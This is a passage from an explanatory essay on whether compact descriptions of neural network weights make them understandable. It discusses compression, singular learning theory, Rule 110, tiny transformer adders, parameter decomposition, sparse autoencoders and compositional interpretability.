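Later experiments support the sceptics on pruning. Grishina and colleagues found that, even with favourable rotations, removing about 15% of Llama-2 13B's parameters raised its loss by 0.16 nats. Removing about 37% raised it by at least 0.8 nats, more than the generous tolerance in the Pythia experiments. Rounding does much less harm. Hao and colleagues used it to halve the memory use of Llama-3 8B, which raised its loss by 0.004 nats. The models differ, but the contrast suggests that language models use most of their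 weights at low precision.

The suspicion about testing also has some support. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Lottery LLM Hypothesis, Rethinking What Abilities Should LLM Compression Preserve?*, observe that researchers mostly judge compressed language models by perplexity or by accuracy on common-sense questions and basic arithmetic. A compressed model could pass these tests and still have lost more demanding abilities.

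Earlier copies of the Pythia models needed fewer levels, which suggests that undertrained models are easier to compress. Urdshals and colleagues also cite *Low-bit quantization favors undertrained LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Ouyang and colleagues. Late in grokking, by contrast, networks become easier to compress as training continues, probably because modular addition has only one rule to learn, while with text there is always more to learn.

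Singular learning theory itself predicts that complexity can rise with more data. For a large number n of examples, Bayesian learning, which weights every possible setting by how well it explains the data, prefers the solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss per example. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 2.0 and a coefficient of 100, and a complex one has a loss of 1.9 and a coefficient of 1,000. The simple one wins up to about 104,000 examples, and beyond that the complex one does. So a preference for simplicity is compatible with a model that keeps getting more complicated, as long as each addition reduces the loss enough.

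The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. A model made up of thousands of short algorithms and a huge store of facts could have a description much shorter than its weight file but still far too long to read. Bushnaq accepted that GPT-3 contains memorised data, and said that researchers could treat this part like a database and concentrate on the rest. He also called it a leap of faith to assume that the short description looks like an algorithm someone could run step by step. Segerie replied that nothing in the argument shows that people could understand it. The commenter similarly argued that reducing a trillion parameters to 100 million effective ones would still leave far too many for a person to comprehend.

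The Pythia experiments can't show how much spare capacity large models have. The estimated coefficients are tiny compared with the number of parameters, which would support Bushnaq if they were reliable. But Urdshals and colleagues doubt the coefficients' absolute values, and the step size of the random walk varies with model size, so comparing small and large models would be unreliable. They also point out that much of a model's capacity is used for memorisation that may not matter for a particular ability. A single ability could therefore compress far better than the whole model.

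### When error correction counts as simplicity

Even a reliable coefficient would depend on more than the length of a program. *Simple versus Short*, an essay by a contributor to the Pythia study, shows this with a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads a program from a tape and carries it out. In the essay's version, each time the machine reads a symbol of the program, there is a small probability that it reads a different symbol instead. These probabilities serve as the weights. They are all zero for the correct program, and the coefficient depends on how quickly the predictions get worse as the probabilities increase.

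If a program needs to read a symbol correctly once, a misreading probability of h makes the output wrong with a probability proportional to h. The loss in this setting grows like the square of that, h², so the symbol contributes 1/2 to the coefficient. Now suppose the program does the whole calculation three times and takes a majority vote. The output is wrong only if at least two runs go wrong, which has a probability of about 3h². The loss then grows like h⁴, and the symbol contributes 1/4. The essay proves a more general result: if a program can recover from any one misreading of a symbol, the loss shrinks at least as fast as h³ when h approaches zero, instead of only as fast as h². (For small h, a higher power means a smaller loss.)

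A longer program can therefore have a lower coefficient. Suppose a program has 100 necessary symbols, each with one possible misreading, and no protection against errors. Its coefficient is 50. If 20 unprotected symbols are added to repeat the calculation and take the vote, the original symbols contribute 25 and the new ones 10, for a total of 35. With enough data, Bayesian learning would favor the 120-symbol version, even though it takes three times as long to run.

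This is consistent with the theorem about message lengths. The theorem's code gives short names to models that occupy a lot of weight space. An error-correcting program occupies more weight space because many slightly damaged versions of it still work, so it gets a shorter name. However, a receiver can identify the model from that name only if they already have the list of representatives.

The argument concerns Bayesian learning, and the essay states that nobody knows whether neural network training also favors error correction. One possible example it suggests is the "backup heads" observed in transformers, which are attention heads that take over when others stop working.

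If training does have this preference, a low coefficient could come from a network with a few essential parts or from one with several copies of each part. For two networks with the same task and loss, the lower coefficient means only that more of the nearby weight settings work equally well. A network with copies would be harder to confirm as a clean algorithm, because disabling one copy might leave the output unchanged, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the part had no role in the calculation.

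## Weights with a short description that are still hard to understand

A person can understand every line of the shortest description of a network's weights and still not know what the network will do. This can happen, for example, when the network repeats one small rule many times.

### A short rule without a shortcut

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at the same moment. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours:

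| Left neighbour | Cell | Right neighbour | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From top to bottom, the last column is 01101110, the binary form of 110. Three ReLU units are enough to compute it. If l, c and r are the values of the left neighbour, the cell and the right neighbour, the next value is

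ReLU(c + r) − ReLU(c + r − 1) − ReLU(l + c + r − 2)

The first two terms together equal 1 if the cell or its right neighbour is 1. The last term subtracts 1 when all three values are 1. For example, 0, 1, 1 gives 2 − 1 − 0 = 1, while 1, 1, 1 gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

A network that applies the rule 1,000 times to a ring of 1,000 cells, using fully connected layers, needs 6 million weights for each step, almost all of them zero. That makes 6 billion weights in total, about as many as in a medium-sized language model. Yet a program of a few lines can print them all, and even ZIP would compress the file to a tiny fraction of its size.

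This network has a clean algorithm that repeats one short step, which anyone can confirm by flipping a cell and watching its neighbours. But nobody knows a quick way to predict whether a particular cell, such as cell 400, will be 1 at the end. The obvious method is to run the network, which takes a million cell updates.

There are good reasons to doubt that a general shortcut exists. Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that Rule 110 is universal, meaning it can run any computer program from a suitable starting row. On an unlimited row, no method can always determine whether a given pattern will ever appear, because it could also determine whether any program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible. For a limited number of steps, running the rule always gives the answer, but Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that predicting a cell is as hard as any problem a computer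 can solve in polynomial time. If many processors working together could find the answer in drastically fewer steps, they could do the same for all of those problems, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

Other rules of the same length do have shortcuts. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. After 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away started as 1, so nobody has to run the steps in between. Rule 90 and Rule 110 each take 8 bits to write down, so their length doesn't show which one a person can predict. A training script with its seed has the same drawback as Rule 110. It is a short description of the weights, but a reader learns little from it until somebody runs it.

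### Ten-digit addition with a few dozen parameters

Rule 110 is an artificial case, because people choose the rule and then build the network. In early 2026, programmers began competing to build the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers, a task that everyone understands. The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos set the challenge, which required at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random problems. The transformer had to write the answer one digit at a time, as a language model would.

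The contest grew out of an experiment with two AI coding assistants. Claude Code trained a network with 6,080 parameters, and Codex trained one with 1,644. By April 2026, the smallest trained network on the leaderboard had 62 parameters, and the smallest with weights chosen by hand had 10. *MicroAdder* (2026), by Zarechnev and Anthropic's language model Claude, reports a trained network with 57 parameters that solved all 10,010 test problems.

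At 32 bits each, 57 parameters take up 228 bytes. A complete table of answers would need 10²⁰ entries of about 34 bits. Even if the code adds several kilobytes, the upper-bound proof shows that the network computes a function far simpler than a typical table of that size. None of the modular addition networks had a description nearly this short relative to its table. The proof applies to whatever function the network computes, which might differ from addition in rare cases. The network made no mistakes on 10,000 random problems, so its error rate is very probably below 0.03%.

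But the parameter count leaves out much of what a description length would include. Under Papailiopoulos's rules, a value used in several places counts once, and fixed position codes don't count. In the 57-parameter network, three parameters and a formula with a sine and a cosine generate the 20 numbers that represent the digits. The formula is part of the code, so it isn't counted. Similarly, in the count for *TinyAdder*, a hand-written network with 36 parameters, a direct copy of a value adds no parameters, and a value sent to many places adds only one. The count also ignores precision. Some of the hand-written networks use 64-bit numbers, which can hold twice as much information as 32-bit ones.

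In the extreme case, someone could write the whole addition procedure into the code and claim zero parameters. The contest rules forbid this by requiring that the code that produces answers also work for other tasks when given different weights. They still allow an architecture that suits addition unusually well. Liu (2026) admits in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* that the construction might be "a bit cheating" because it may be overfitted to the task. A rival contest run by the investment firm Paradigm has a stricter count, which includes frozen parameters and most other stored numbers, according to its *About the Addition Competition*. The 57-parameter network has ten values that are fixed before training, so it would score at least 67 there if they were stored as parameters.

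Zarechnev and Claude started from a network with 242 parameters and shrank it in twelve steps. They looked for regularities in the trained weights and built them into the next architecture. For example, one version placed the digits on an ellipse whose two radii differed by only 0.5%, so the next version used a circle and saved a parameter. Much of the compression therefore moved information from the weights into the code. The compression also depended on people noticing patterns, just as a compressor can find rotations only if someone has programmed it to look for them.

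### How much anyone knows about the trained adders

The algorithms in the hand-written networks are known because somebody wrote them, but there are only partial explanations of the trained ones. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* describes the predecessor of the 57-parameter network. In that network, the digits lie along an arc, and the attention head averages the two digits to be added. One coordinate of that average reflects their sum, and two hidden units detect whether the sum reaches 10, which would produce a carry.

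Zarechnev and Claude are less consistent about how the smaller network handles carries. They argue at one point that it must work out carries from the input digits alone, because the earlier digits of the answer are not available. Elsewhere, they say that it passes carries along through the digits it has already written. The second explanation is at least possible, since the network writes the last digit of the answer first. A column has produced a carry exactly when its answer digit is smaller than the sum of its two input digits. For example, 7 + 8 leaves a 5, which is less than 15, while 3 + 4 plus an incoming carry leaves an 8, which is not less than 7.

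To find out which account is right, someone would have to intervene on the network. The final compression step makes such tests harder because one matrix of ten numbers now has three functions. It prepares what the attention head copies, carries the hidden units' results back into the residual stream, and helps choose the output digit. Changing one of these numbers to test one function also disturbs the other two. In the project's code repository, Zarechnev, under the name evindor, calls the write-up a weekend project and "not a real scientific paper", so it would be unfair to expect it to include such tests.

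Larger networks trained to add suggest that the procedure a network learns can be more complicated than the task. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* finds that a one-layer transformer works on each digit separately and uses different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits of the answer.

The best evidence that a network with few parameters can still be hard to understand comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on algorithmic tasks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, offers them as hard test cases for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. According to a summary of *AlgZoo*, the largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, or 128 bytes at 32 bits each. Their standard is demanding, and larger networks would count as understood under a looser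 one. Still, even the largest network in the collection takes up less than 6 KB, far less than any of the compressed modular addition networks.

### Whether a ZIP file counts as understanding

In *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel credits Jake Mendel, an interpretability researcher, with asking why a ZIP file of the weights does not count as understanding, even though ZIP probably compresses them better than any interpretability method does. One partial answer is that most of ZIP's saving comes from the number format. A more efficient format would save a few dozen of the 57-parameter adder's 228 bytes, but the adder's weights would be just as hard to read.

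Gietelink Oldenziel proposes a further requirement, that a reader should be able to answer a question about one part of the network by reading only a small part of the description. A ZIP file does not allow this, because its pointers refer to earlier passages that the reader has to unpack first.

The proposal takes its name from locally decodable codes, which let anyone recover a single bit of a message by reading a few bits of its encoded version, even if some of that version is damaged. The Hadamard code, for example, requires reading only two bits, but it turns a 20-bit message into about a million bits. The encoded length of every code that needs only two readings grows exponentially with the length of the message. Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that understanding may involve a similar trade-off between brevity and ease of access.

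The analogy probably overstates the extra length needed, because these codes are so long in order to protect against damage, which an explanation does not need to do. Without that requirement, someone could cut the weight file into blocks and zip each one separately. One commenter notes that ZIP's method is fairly easy to adapt in this way. But the blocks would be no easier to understand than the original ZIP file. People already find uncompressed weights unreadable, even though they can look up any single weight directly.

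A commenter asks why the parts of an explanation should match parts of the original file. In the rotated network that computes the fraction of "x" symbols, the variable for "x" is a simple part of the program, but its 14 coordinates are spread over many weights. A question about that variable has a short answer, even though no small piece of the file contains the variable.

Another commenter thinks composition matters more than locality. On this view, a good description has parts with clear interfaces, so a person can reason about one part without unpacking the others, and doing so stays roughly as easy as the system grows. The 57-parameter adder does badly by this standard because it uses one matrix for three purposes. The Rule 110 network does very well because each cell passes on only a 0 or a 1, but the outcome after 1,000 steps is no easier to predict.

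The same discussion uses differential equations from physics as a comparison. A differential equation can be short even though its solutions are complicated, and adding two equations does not simply add their solutions. A useful description must therefore limit how much a person has to compute as well as how much they have to read.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives another reason why some compression is not understanding. Johannes Kepler condensed Tycho Brahe's records of planetary positions into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by copying them in shorthand, but Kepler's laws show how the positions depend on each other, so they also predict positions that Brahe never recorded. The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding a subject means having a model of its connections. Such a model makes compression possible,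 because nobody needs to store what they can predict, but compression is also possible without one, as with the shorthand.

They also argue that people prefer short principles partly because they need to show others what they understand and teach it to them. Training a network only to predict well creates no such need, so it can lead to what they call "opaque understanding", in which the predictions are good but the model behind them is too complicated to read. Compressing such a network into a ZIP file would not make it readable, because unzipping the file would give back the same complicated model.

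### Describing the mechanisms used on each input

Several researchers still prefer shorter descriptions, but of something other than the weight file. Mendel developed attribution-based parameter decomposition with Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim and Lee Sharkey. Sharkey explains the method in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*.

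The method treats all of a network's weights as one long list θ and looks for components, each a list of the same length, such that

θ ≈ θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C

Training the components involves three aims:

- Their sum should match the original weights.
- As few of them as possible should be needed on any one input.
- Each should be simple, which here means that its matrices have a low total rank and so consist of few patterns.

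To find out which components matter for an input, the method first runs the network with all of them. It estimates each component's influence from the gradients, which measure how the outputs would respond to small changes in the weights. It then runs the network again with only the k most influential components and adjusts them so that the output matches the original.

All three aims are necessary. A single component containing the whole network would match the weights exactly and be the only component needed for any input. The penalty on rank rules this out because that component would be about as complicated as the network itself.

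Filan questions why the method counts the components used on each input instead of the total. A network might use components 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on another, even though the same three components could have handled both. Sharkey replies that the total should be small. He expects components to merge if the network uses the same mechanism for both inputs, because each component must match what the network does.

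A lookup table makes Filan's concern more pressing. The network described earlier, which stores 1,000 arbitrary labels, splits into 1,000 rank-1 components, one for each label. It uses only one component per input, so the description for any single input is very short. The decomposition would correctly reveal the table, but the short description per input would not be evidence that the network had learned a general rule.

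Modular addition poses the opposite problem. If a network uses five frequencies on every input, grouping them in one component uses fewer components than separating them and need not raise the total rank. Little in the method therefore favors separating them, although a person would want to consider each frequency on its own.

The developers tested the method on toy models, including one that researchers at Anthropic had designed. They knew what parts to expect, so they could check whether the method recovered them. This is a good test of whether short descriptions can lead to the right mechanisms in simple networks. In larger networks, nobody knows the correct parts in advance. Sharkey is undecided about whether these larger networks have a true decomposition or whether the shortest explanation is simply the one people prefer.

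### Describing activations with fewer bits

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually train it to use as few features as possible at once, hoping that each will have a clear meaning.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose minimising the number of bits instead. If L₀ features out of D are active and each active value takes B bits, describing the activations takes at most about

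L₀ (B + log₂ D)

bits, because the description has to identify each active feature as well as give its value. For one autoencoder trained on GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, although the comparison is uneven because the autoencoder loses some information.

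At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active for each passage, which is as sparse as possible. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the description length as 13,993 bits per token, but they seem to have multiplied two quantities that their formula adds. The formula gives 7 bits for the value and 1,999 for the entry, or 2,006 in total. Their conclusion still holds, since 1,405 is less than 2,006, but by a much smaller margin.

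The comparison also leaves out the size of the dictionary. The one for GPT-2 has 25,000 × 768 entries, or 19.2 million. At 8 bits per entry, it would take about 39,000 tokens for the bits saved to equal the bits needed to store the dictionary. The dictionary of all possible passages would be too large for any computer to store.

Counting bits can also discourage features that split a concept unnecessarily. Suppose features A and B are each active 10% of the time, independently. Describing them separately takes 0.94 bits on average. An autoencoder could instead learn three features, for A alone, B alone and both together. This lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19, so a penalty on active features favours the split, but the description grows to 0.95 bits. If A and B nearly always occurred together, the three features would give the shorter description.

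Ayonrinde and colleagues require independent additivity as well as short descriptions. This means that the explanation of several active features should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise a reader would have to consider how every combination of features interacts.

The researchers trained autoencoders of different widths to the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits, to test whether the shortest description is also the easiest to understand. The narrowest ones learned dots and small fragments, while the widest learned features that resembled whole digits from the training set. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could appear in several digits. Strokes are a sensible way to break down handwriting, so this result supports a link between short descriptions and understandable ones. But the researchers used only this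 one simple dataset and judged the features by looking at samples. They did not test whether people could use the strokes to predict what a network would do.

### A description length that includes the reader

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, add the difficulty of interpretation to the description length itself. They represent a network as a diagram of components connected by wires, which may differ from its original layers. The length to minimise is

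L(wiring) + L(components) + L(interpretation)

where the last term is the cost of connecting the components to ideas that a person understands. The explanation must also be faithful, meaning that someone could reconstruct each component from its explanation to within a chosen tolerance. Gauderis and colleagues prove that this total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation.

By this measure, dividing a network into different parts improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits on wiring and components as it adds to the interpretation. Compression can therefore make a network harder to understand. The 57-parameter adder may be an example, because reusing one matrix for three jobs removed ten parameters but means a reader has to work out which job the matrix is doing in each place.

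Gauderis and colleagues also prove that compression always gives a more concise explanation if the code never gives one form of the network a shorter description than another form that is easier to interpret. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show how to find such a code. They suggest giving short descriptions to forms that people are likely to find readable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. Experiments would have to check whether these forms are in fact more readable. Gauderis and colleagues cite other groups' results, including the sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, as signs that such forms often are. In Gao's experiments, though, spreading the same number of weights over a larger network made it more readable and its description slightly longer.

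Their paper is theoretical, and they acknowledge that researchers have studied how much is needed to interpret a representation far less than how much is needed to write it down. They also note that standard complexity measures assume a reader with unlimited computing power, and they suggest epiplexity, a recent measure for readers with limited computing power, as a possible replacement. The Rule 110 network shows why the reader's computing power matters. Its wiring repeats, its component fits in 8 bits, and anyone can interpret the eight-row table, so its total length is tiny. Yet a reader who wants to know its final state may still have to carry out a million updates.
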